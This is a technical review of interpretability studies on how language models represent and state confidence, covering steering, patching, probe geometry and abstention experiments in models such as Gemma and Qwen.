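Larger models provide better evidence of generality. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they had it rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 9. For each of five datasets, they built a vector by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings. Within each model, every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (an angle of less than 32 degrees).

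Cheng and colleagues took the activations just before the model wrote a digit, so the vectors might have been similar only because they all encoded "write a high digit". To check this, they repeated the test with a scale from 1 to 100 and with the words "low", "medium" and "high", and report that the direction was robust to these changes. Their results also show a ceiling effect. On the ten-point scale, subtracting each model's best vector lowered the average rating by 3.3 to 5.2 points, while adding it raised the rating by only 0.9 to 1.2.

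Miao and Ungar also took vectors from their base models and applied them to the versions trained as assistants:

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 38.6 | 11.4 | 37.6 |
| −0.50 | 75.5 | 39.2 | 46.7 |
| −0.25 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 63.2 |
| 0.25 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.50 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 86.6 |
| 0.75 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 90.2 |

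The vectors still worked, but the effect of steering strength on stated confidence was far from linear in Qwen and Llama, which started at about 88% confidence. A strength of −0.25 lowered Llama's confidence by two points, while −0.5 lowered it by 49. This could happen if the model strongly favored a few high ratings, because weak steering would rarely change which rating it gave.

Miao and Ungar suggest that assistant training leaves the confidence signal in place but that the model fails to express it accurately. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a direction that changes the stated number survives training. Such a direction could change the number even if it held no information about the model's chance of being right.

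### When does the model form its rating?

Miao and Ungar's models rated problems they had not yet answered, whereas Kumaran and colleagues studied how a model rates an answer it has already given, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. In their prompt, a line break followed Gemma's earlier answer to a trivia question. This line break is the post-answer position. After it came the rating instructions and a final colon, and then Gemma wrote its rating.

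They compared two accounts of how the model produces its stated confidence. In the "just-in-time" account, the model computes its confidence at the final colon from the question and answer. In the "cached retrieval" account, it assesses the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break after the answer, and retrieves it at the final colon. This line break comes before the request for a rating, so Gemma cannot use that request when computing the activation there.

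Steering the line break with a confidence vector worked best about ten layers earlier than steering the final colon. The effect at the line break suggests that Gemma assesses the answer at least partly before the final colon. Steering the last token of the answer also worked, but this is harder to interpret because it may change the answer that the model goes on to assess.

Steering at the colon just before the answer, or at the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. The model uses the activation at that colon to choose the first token, so this result is evidence against the idea that stated confidence simply reflects how strongly the model favored its answer when it began writing.

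Steering alone can't show where the model normally represents its confidence, because adding an artificial vector might change the rating even at a place the model doesn't normally use. The other experiments mostly avoid this problem by moving, averaging or blocking the model's own activations.

**Patching.** Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so Gemma could no longer tell what the answer was. In 200 trials where its confidence had been high, its rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at one token and one layer, leaving the rest of the damage in place. The measure of success was

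$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{original} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence. If the damage had lowered confidence from 95% to 5%, for example, this would bring it back to about 27%. Restoring the next token did not help. Restoring the final colon at late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, which is unsurprising because the model computes its rating directly from the colon's activation.

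The line break therefore holds enough information to raise the rating even when the answer is unreadable, but only about a quarter of the lost confidence returned. Kumaran and colleagues expected only a partial recovery because the damage still spread through every other token and layer.

**Noising.** Patching shows what effect a position can have, but the model might not normally need that position. The noising experiment left the answer intact and replaced the activation at a single token with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removed the information specific to the current answer. Replacing the activation at the line break partly disrupted Gemma's ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Replacing it at the final colon also partly disrupted them, but only after layer 30, and replacing it at the token after the line break had no effect. Gemma therefore relies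 on the line break to some extent, although the incomplete disruption suggests that it can also get the information elsewhere.

Kumaran and colleagues moved the line break's activation from one trial to another to test whether it holds an assessment of the answer or the answer's content. Gemma's rating fell when a high-confidence trial received an activation from a low-confidence trial, and rose with the opposite swap. Because any foreign activation could disturb the model, they also swapped activations between trials with similar confidence. Compared with these control swaps, the swaps between high and low confidence moved the ratings further toward the confidence of the trial that supplied the activation, with the largest effect at layer 26.

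This makes it unlikely that the line break holds only the answer's content, but it does not completely isolate confidence. The researchers matched the trials for length but not for difficulty, and low-confidence donors probably came from harder questions, so the transferred activation could partly represent the question's difficulty.

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers can block it between chosen tokens. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt that asked for a confidence rating as a single digit from 0 to 9. They blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time and counted how often the rating changed.

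| Token receiving information | Token it could no longer read | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon | Question and answer | About 10% |
| Final colon | Token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| Final colon | Line break | Up to 21%, around layers 30–36 |
| Line break | Answer | About 20%, around layers 22–28 |

The first row is the most direct evidence against just-in-time computation. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than preventing it from attending to an irrelevant token. The last two rows suggest that the model gathers information from the answer at the line break and retrieves it at the final colon several layers later.

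However, blocking the connection between the line break and the final colon left about four in five ratings unchanged. In the longer prompt, blocking it had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens in between pass the information along.

In a broader test with the longer prompt, the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer, and about 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% changed. The line break therefore transmits much of the information the rating depends on, but not all of it.

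### What does the post-answer position represent?

The simplest possibility is that the post-answer position holds a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by trying to predict Gemma's stated confidence from six such summaries, including the average, the lowest and the highest log-probability in the answer. Together they explained 10% of the variance. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%:

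$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{token probabilities}} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

The 38% figure is from layer 40, well after the layers where steering the line break worked best, so it measures what a probe can read there rather than what the model uses. The figure also depends on how the probe is fitted. Another analysis at the same position explained about 75% of the variance, probably because it used a different regularization penalty.

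Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question. Stated confidence contained information beyond the answer's average token log-probability, but it was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers on these trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the log-probability.

In a later study that included the same model, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence could predict. The remainder was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers, but it still predicted whether the model would later keep its answer. Much of the additional 38% may therefore reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer rather than the answer's accuracy.

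*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of evaluation. The researchers asked Gemma whether its trivia answers were correct, and it rejected 32% of the wrong ones but only 2% of the right ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probabilities did not (0.48). When the researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones of their own, it detected unrelated answers much more reliably than plausible ones, as one would expect if the model compares the answer with the question.

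A smaller model appeared less sensitive to correctness. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B had rated highly and replaced them with other answers. They then measured the model's raw token score for high ratings minus its score for low ones. This difference fell by 8.5 with the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer, and 8.7 with an unrelated one, such as "board game" as a person's occupation. They conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not it is true.

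That conclusion may be too broad, because Zhao and colleagues focused on cases where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence and excluded cases where the substitution raised it. Their test shows that Qwen often gives its own answer a higher confidence rating than the correct one, but not that its ratings are always insensitive to correctness.

### Information the model doesn't use

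Besides the token after the line break, there are other places where a probe can read stated confidence but steering has no effect. The table shows the pattern Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma with the longer prompt.

| Token | Can a probe read stated confidence? | Does steering change the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | Weakly, R² about 0.2 | No |
| Line break after the answer | Yes, R² about 0.75 | Yes, most at layers 21–25 |
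| Next token | Yes | No |
| A colon within the rating instructions | Yes | No |
| Final colon | Yes | Yes, most at layers 30–35 |

This can happen because attention copies information forward whether or not later steps use it. Once the line break represents an assessment of the answer, the tokens after it can contain traces of it. A probe trained on one of those tokens will find a real statistical relationship. But if the information at the final colon comes from elsewhere, changing the trace will not affect the rating.

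The error-detection study found the same pattern in a different task. Kumaran and colleagues measured how well Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, using d′, a score for which 0 means no separation. Making the answer unreadable reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token, or one nine positions after the line break, did not help at any layer, even though probes could predict Gemma's verdict from both.

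Removing information can also give a misleading result, because a model may use a token even if removing that token's information has no effect. In the same study, replacing the line break's activation with an average had no effect on Gemma's error detection at any layer. Replacing the activation of the answer's last token at layer 27 reduced d′ to 0.82, and replacing both tokens' activations reduced it to 0.31. The two tokens seem to hold overlapping information, so Gemma can do without the line break as long as the other token is intact.

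A single failed intervention therefore doesn't show that a model doesn't use the information at a token. The evidence that the model doesn't use the information at the token after the line break is fairly strong, because steering, patching, noising and swapping all failed there.

### Other models, and the limits of the evidence

Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break also affected Gemma's ratings when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and when the questions came from BigMath, a mathematics dataset, or MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On MMLU, swapping had a clear effect mainly when a low-confidence trial received a high-confidence activation, perhaps because Gemma gave mostly high ratings there. The main findings also held in Qwen2.5-7B, though steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma.

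Results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping worked at the line break after its final answer, but noising did not. Probes read the model's confidence more accurately as its written reasoning went on, and by the last token of the reasoning they did about as well as at the line break. The model may therefore be able to carry this information directly from the reasoning to the final colon when the line break is unavailable.

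To check that they were not simply disrupting the model, Kumaran and colleagues compared their changes with the natural variation between activations. They report that the changes stayed within it, but this is true only of the smaller of their two main steering vectors, which still changed the ratings. With the larger one, the steered activations had a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.992 to 0.994, slightly outside the range of 0.998 to 1 that covered 90% of natural pairs. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because changes of similar size at the next token had no effect.

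Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the main pathway in the settings they studied, but not the only one. The partial recovery from patching and the ratings that survived attention blocking both suggest that other pathways contribute. They did not test whether telling a model to sound certain or uncertain changes the assessment after the answer or only the final step of writing a rating.

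Miao and Ungar derived their steering vectors from prompts that gave such instructions, and applied the vectors at late layers. The vectors may therefore mostly affect how the model turns an assessment into a number, rather than the assessment itself.

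## Are being right and stating high confidence encoded in the same direction?

One linear probe can estimate from a model's activations how likely it is to answer correctly, and another can predict the confidence it will state. Miao and Ungar argue that the two probes' directions are almost perpendicular, whereas if they were the same, stated confidence would be a good guide to accuracy. They conclude that unreliable stated confidence is a failure of readout, meaning the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when it writes a rating.

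### The case for separate directions

The detailed evidence comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. On held-out questions, the best ridge probe for stated confidence explained 85% of the variation, and the best one for accuracy explained 55%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Comparing one weight vector per property can miss some overlap, since a model may represent each property along several directions. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each property. They compressed the activations to 200 numbers, fitted a ridge probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the last two steps on what was left. Each property's ten directions and all their combinations make up a subspace.

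Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and each later angle is found the same way among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The average angle was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random subspaces of the same size. The closest pair was 57 degrees apart at layer 3 and more than 62 degrees apart at later layers, compared with about 65 degrees expected for random subspaces, so the early layers may have slightly more overlap than chance.

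Miao and Ungar also removed one property's ten directions and tried to predict the other property from what remained. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, while the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, depending on the layer, without the stated-confidence directions. Removing a property's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero, so those directions held nearly all the information about it that a linear probe could use.

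### What a small cosine shows

Random vectors with many entries are almost always close to perpendicular. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so the cosine between two random vectors with that many entries is typically about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.017. The largest of 28 such cosines, one for each layer, would usually be about 0.04. By this measure, the two probes' weights are no more alike than random vectors.

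Perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores, however. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the weights of the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\text{corr}(w_a\cdot h,\; w_c\cdot h) = \frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a}\,\sqrt{w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}}$$

This equals the ordinary cosine if the entries have equal variance and are uncorrelated, which is far from true of real activations.

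Suppose activations have two entries, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The accuracy probe has weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first entry, and the stated-confidence probe has weights (0, 1), so it uses only the second. The cosine between their weights is 0, but the correlation between their scores is 0.8. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) have a cosine of −0.62 but uncorrelated scores. Removing directions doesn't reveal the relationship either. In the first example, the accuracy probe works exactly as well after the second entry is deleted, even though that entry was strongly correlated with its score.

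In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to several kinds of truth and lying in Llama 3.3 70B and tested each probe on the other datasets. The formula above predicted almost perfectly how well the probes transferred (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). The ordinary cosine counts all directions equally, but the activations, which had 8,192 entries, varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Ying and colleagues also extracted five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false statements across all the domains, so two directions can be perpendicular and still carry information about the same thing.

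Miao and Ungar's two remaining tests avoid much of this problem because they compare the directions' predictions rather than their angles. In the first, they took the five leading directions for each property and searched for the combinations whose scores correlated most strongly. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and most layers had a maximum between 0.23 and 0.36. In the second, they used one property's directions to predict the other property, and these explained at most 5.6% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. So the two signals are only weakly related in this model.

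That is good evidence that the two directions are separate, but it does not explain why stated confidence is inaccurate. If a model's confidence ratings are only weakly correlated with whether it is right, a probe that predicts the ratings well and a probe that predicts accuracy well must give weakly correlated scores, whatever caused the mismatch. The model might have a sound assessment of its accuracy that it fails to report, or it might have no assessment at all, with the accuracy probe detecting the difficulty of the question.

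### Probe weights and average differences

The cosine also depends on how the researcher finds the directions. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair using the method from contrastive activation addition. They subtracted the average activation for low stated confidence from the average for high stated confidence, then did the same for low and high accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two directions rose from about zero in the early layers to 0.26 at layer 21, an angle of 75 degrees.

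In the two-entry example, the methods disagree when accuracy depends only on the first entry and stated confidence only on the second. Because the entries rise and fall together, questions with high accuracy also have a higher second entry, so the average difference for accuracy points along (1, 0.8). For stated confidence, it points along (0.8, 1). The cosine between these two directions is 0.98, while the cosine between the probes' weights is 0.

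In real models, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from the average difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares each probe's weights with the pattern of activation that goes with a high score, which was almost identical to the average difference. The median cosine between the weights and this pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the extreme case where two probes in Qwen had exactly the same pattern but their weights were otherwise unrelated, the cosine between the weights would be about 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.05. A cosine near zero between probe weights is therefore compatible with a large overlap between the average differences.

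Noise also pushes cosines toward zero. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions to two halves of the same data. In one model, with English text and last-token activations, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for average differences but only 0.52 for probe weights. A cosine between directions for two different properties should therefore be judged against the cosine between two estimates of the same property. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison for directions computed from patient records and calls it a split-half reliability ceiling.

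Average differences have the opposite weakness, since they include anything else that differs between the groups. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for six properties related to how a model monitors itself were nearly perpendicular in all five models tested, with an average cosine below 0.06. But a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variation among the average differences, and it seemed to represent only that the prompt had been modified. Average differences also overlap more by chance. If Qwen's activations varied equally along 100 directions and hardly at all along the others, the cosine between two unrelated average differences would typically have a magnitude of about 0.1, rather than 0.017.

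A cosine of 0.26 is still high compared with other results. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between right and wrong answers on each of three tests (science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions). In the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the science and biology differences was 0.31, and between science and misconceptions it was 0.17. In Llama 3.1 8B, no pair exceeded 0.10. The set-ups differ, but by this measure stated confidence was about as close to accuracy as correctness on one test was to correctness on another.

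Two directions can be separated by a large angle and still have similar effects on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found three directions for refusing to answer in Qwen3-1.7B. One came from a probe, one from a feature in a learned dictionary of activation patterns, and one from directly maximizing the probability of words that open a refusal. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet adding any one of them made the model begin most of its wrong answers with the opening of a refusal. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect at moderate strengths.

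### A reversal when one prompt asks for both

Miao and Ungar also used a joint prompt, which asks the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. They again computed average differences for stated confidence and for accuracy. The cosine between the two was now negative at every layer, and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect. They hypothesize that solving a problem activates directions related to effort, and that the model treats these as a sign of engagement instead of difficulty, which makes it more confident on problems that are harder for it.

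The published prompt does not fit this explanation well, because the instruction to "First rate your confidence" comes before the instruction to solve the problem. According to the methods section, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, so the reversal is present before the model has written any reasoning. The model could have started working on the problem internally while processing the prompt, but it could do the same when asked only for a rating.

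The change in the prompt alone may alter the directions. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so its last token comes immediately before the number. The joint prompt ends with the format for the final answer, after which the model could begin with a rating, a solution or something else. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on a direction that separates prompts framed as evaluations from prompts framed as real use. Directions from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the surrounding text was the same, but the cosine fell to 0.37 when the text differed.

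A change of wording could easily reduce a cosine of 0.26 to zero, but a cosine of −0.63 requires some feature that goes with high accuracy and low stated confidence, or the reverse. Problem length could be such a feature. Suppose the first entry of a direction represents the model's assessment of its chances and the second represents length. The model tends to get shorter problems right, so the accuracy direction might be (1, −2). If length has no effect on ratings in the rating-only prompt, the stated-confidence direction is (1, 0), and the cosine is 0.45. If longer problems receive higher ratings under the joint prompt, the stated-confidence direction might become (1, 2). The cosine would then fall to −0.6, even though the entry for the model's assessment is unchanged.

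Another possibility is that the model gave higher ratings to problems it was more likely to get wrong. The researchers grouped questions by stated confidence and by accuracy, so a negative correlation between the two would tend to make the cosine negative. Comparing ratings with accuracy under each prompt would test this without using activations. Base models also don't reliably follow instructions, so the joint prompt may have produced usable ratings for only some questions, possibly atypical ones.

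The main comparison also mixes layers, since 0.26 comes from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15. The sign differs between the prompts regardless, but these two numbers don't measure the size of the reversal at any single layer. A better test of contamination would keep the final words of the prompt the same and vary whether the model solves the problem before or after it gives its rating.

### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

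Even if stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, it may predict whether a model will give its answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran tested this by having each model answer a question and then rate its confidence in a separate prompt. A later prompt showed the model the question and its answer again, and the model chose whether to give the answer or abstain. The earlier prompts did not mention this choice.

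The main experiment tested four models without extended reasoning on multiple-choice versions of factual questions (SimpleQA) and on harder science and engineering questions (MMLU-Pro). The table shows AUROCs on SimpleQA for ratings chosen from ten verbal categories and for token-probability confidence. The "decision" columns show how well each score separated answers the model kept from answers it withheld.

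| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median difference of 0.13. For token-probability confidence, the median difference was 0.02, but the differences for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA were much larger. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations for four reasoning models.

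The original decision prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. A neutral prompt without this warning gave similar differences, even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The ratings were the same under both prompts, so they can't simply be early reports of a fixed decision. They are more like a score that the model compares with a threshold, which is stricter or looser depending on the instructions.

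A threshold can produce the difference by itself. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right inaccurately, reports that estimate honestly, and abstains whenever it is below 60%. Its stated confidence then predicts the decision to abstain perfectly, but predicts correctness only as well as the underlying estimate does. Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing from stated confidence the part that token-probability confidence could predict. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was at chance for correctness, at 0.49. When stated confidence was instead removed from token-probability confidence, the remainder predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

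Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component related to commitment and unrelated to truth. This conclusion relies on the assumption that if ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the noise would not predict whether the model keeps its answer. But the same noise could affect both, since a model with a misconception may rate a wrong answer highly and keep it because of the same misconception. That error would predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

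The remaining part of stated confidence was sometimes higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, its AUROC for correctness was 0.41. Kumaran treats this as strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account, but the subtraction itself could cause it. If the two measures share something unrelated to correctness, subtracting the shared part removes more information about correctness than the ratings contained.

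### The decision inside the model

Gemma 4's activations immediately after the answer predicted whether it would later abstain (AUROC 0.94) much better than whether the answer was correct (0.66). Kumaran found almost the same gap in Gemma 3 (0.95 and 0.64). Scores from Gemma 4's decision probe fell into two distinct groups. The smaller group held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

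The cosine between the weights of the decision probe and the correctness probe was −0.01 in Gemma 4 and about −0.03 in Gemma 3. Neither probe was trained on stated confidence, so the result does not directly confirm Miao and Ungar's finding. The Gemma 4 result is also unsurprising, because good probes for two nearly unrelated outcomes should give nearly unrelated scores. The model abstained on 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones, a correlation of only about 0.04 between abstaining and being wrong.

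A decision should also be easier to predict than correctness. Kazei argues that refusing is the model's own decision, so something in its activations must produce it, while correctness depends on facts about the world that the model need not represent. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probe for whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question. For correctness, the advantage was at most 3 points. But in Llama 3.2 3B, correctness probes beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two trivia datasets.

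Stated confidence and token-probability confidence were harder to separate in Gemma's activations. The cosine between Kumaran's average-difference vectors for the two measures was at most 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, but about 0.80 (an angle of 37 degrees) in Gemma 3. The rank correlation between the two measures in Gemma 3 was only 0.32 on SimpleQA. The vectors were therefore much more alike than the measures, which tends to happen with average differences when activations vary mostly along a few directions.

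Kumaran steered Gemma 4 with the part of the stated-confidence vector that was perpendicular to the token-probability vector, adding it at the last token of the decision prompt with 12% of the activation's length. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering with the part unique to the token-probability vector also changed the abstention rate, so abstention depends on more than the direction linked to stated confidence.

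### Failed readout, self-evaluation or readiness to commit

Miao and Ungar's failed-readout interpretation requires the model to have information about its accuracy that its output doesn't reveal. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Adding activations to a detector that already used information from the model's output raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, which depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were at most 0.004, partly because the detector was already close to perfect.

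Other results suggest that the hidden information is often limited. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models generated free-form answers, ten simple features of the written answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The study also used a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wording of the proposal contained no clues to whether it was correct. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's verdict 0.59, so the activations contained information missing from the verdict. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the verdict 0.54.

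Kumaran's results are also difficult to explain as a failed readout. The correctness probe did no better than a combination of the model's ratings and token probabilities in Gemma 4, and only slightly better in Gemma 3 (0.64 compared with 0.59). If these models encode much more information about their accuracy than they express, a linear probe at this position did not find it. Most of the information missing from the ratings seems to be available in the token probabilities.

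A second interpretation is that stated confidence is a real but unreliable self-evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues support this with evidence that Gemma assesses its answer immediately after writing it. They compare this assessment to second-order theories of confidence in psychology, in which confidence comes from a separate evaluation of a choice rather than from the evidence that produced it. Such an evaluation could use cues such as whether the answer is the right type or sounds plausible. It would detect some errors and miss others, and its mistakes would influence both the rating and the later decision.

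Kumaran's third interpretation, readiness to commit, treats the rating as mainly a sign of what the model will do. It explains why ratings predict decisions much better than correctness, but not all models show this pattern. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the model had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

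The rank correlation between ratings and choices was −0.07. The models gave ratings of 90 or higher about 87% of the time, yet passed on 27% of the questions they rated that highly. A model that acted on a 90% chance of being right would never have passed. Verbal labels such as "mostly guessing" correlated somewhat better with choices, at 0.25. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that stated confidence depends too heavily on the format of the question to be a stable property of the model. Ratings crowded near the top of a scale can't predict much, so this is weak evidence against a commitment signal in larger models. But it suggests that the interpretation may not apply to models as small as those Miao and Ungar studied.

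An unreliable self-evaluation is the simplest explanation for most of these findings. It accounts for the weak link with accuracy, the stronger link with later decisions and the effect of steering on abstention, without assuming hidden knowledge or a separate commitment signal. A researcher could test it against readiness to commit by telling the model, before it gives its rating, that a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The warning gives the model no new information about whether its answer is right, so a rating that estimates correctness should stay the same, while one that expresses readiness to commit should fall.

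## Does steering confidence change what a model does?

A vector that only makes a model more likely to write high numbers will raise its stated confidence, but it should not change whether the model answers a question or declines, or whether it rechecks its work. A change in these choices is therefore stronger evidence than a change in stated confidence that the vector affects something the model uses as confidence. However, if the examples used to build the vector already differ in how close the model came to declining, the vector may directly change whether the model declines, without changing its assessment of its answer.

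### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers gave each SimpleQA question four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

To build the vector, they calculated a margin for each question:

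$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_5$$

Here $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the probabilities Gemma assigned to the four answers and $C_5$ is the probability it assigned to abstaining, all after temperature scaling. The vector is the difference between the average activations for 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones. Gemma answered all 50 correctly. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma chose an option.

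They then added this vector or its opposite while Gemma answered 500 other questions. The added vectors were 1.5% to 6% as long as a typical activation, compared with 25% to 75% in Miao and Ungar's main experiments. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The table shows the two extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

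| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest toward low confidence | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
| Strongest toward high confidence | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

Steering had a large effect on abstention, and general disruption is an unlikely cause because opposite vectors had opposite effects. But steering mostly changed how often Gemma abstained, and had little effect on how well it chose which questions to abstain on. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, Gemma answered about 60 more questions in every 100 and got about half of those right. The answers it withheld under low-confidence steering were therefore almost as accurate as the ones it still gave.

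This is unsurprising, because the steered token holds little information about correctness. When the researchers fitted a probe at that token, using prompts without the option to abstain, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

### The mediation analysis

Steering could make Gemma abstain less in two ways. Gemma could become more confident in its answers, or it could require less confidence before giving one. The researchers tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Their variable for confidence measures how much probability moves from abstaining to the best answer:

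$$M_1 = \bigl[\max C_i - \max C_i^{\text{base}}\bigr] - \bigl[C_5 - C_5^{\text{base}}\bigr]$$

"Base" marks values without steering, and $i$ runs over the four answers. For the decision rule, they fitted one curve with steering and one without, each predicting abstention from Gemma's confidence in its best answer. The second variable is the gap between the two curves at a given confidence.

Each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. Redistributed confidence accounted for about 0.55 of this drop, or 67.1%, and a changed decision rule accounted for 26.2%. The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

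The effect that remained after accounting for both variables was 0.32, or 39% of the total. The three percentages add up to more than 130%. The researchers attribute this to the logistic model, in which the parts need not sum to the total.

A more serious problem is that the confidence variable includes the decision it is meant to explain. Rearranging the formula gives

$$M_1 = m - m^{\text{base}}$$

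so $M_1$ is just the change in the margin. Gemma always chose the most probable option, which means that it abstained exactly when the margin was below zero. If a question's margin is 0.12 without steering, Gemma will abstain once steering lowers it by more than 0.12. Anyone who knows the original margin and $M_1$ can work out the decision with certainty, whatever the steering vector represents. The estimated share probably falls below 100% only because the regression does not include the original margin and divides the effect among several correlated variables.

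A change in the model's tendency to answer would also count as a change in confidence. Suppose abstaining has a probability of 40%, the best answer has 30%, and the other three answers share 30%. A vector lowers only the raw score for abstaining, by 1. Abstaining then falls to about 20% and the best answer rises to about 40%, because the probabilities must sum to 100%. $M_1$ is 0.30, and Gemma switches from abstaining to answering. But the probabilities of the four answers relative to one another have not changed, and the best answer still has half of their total.

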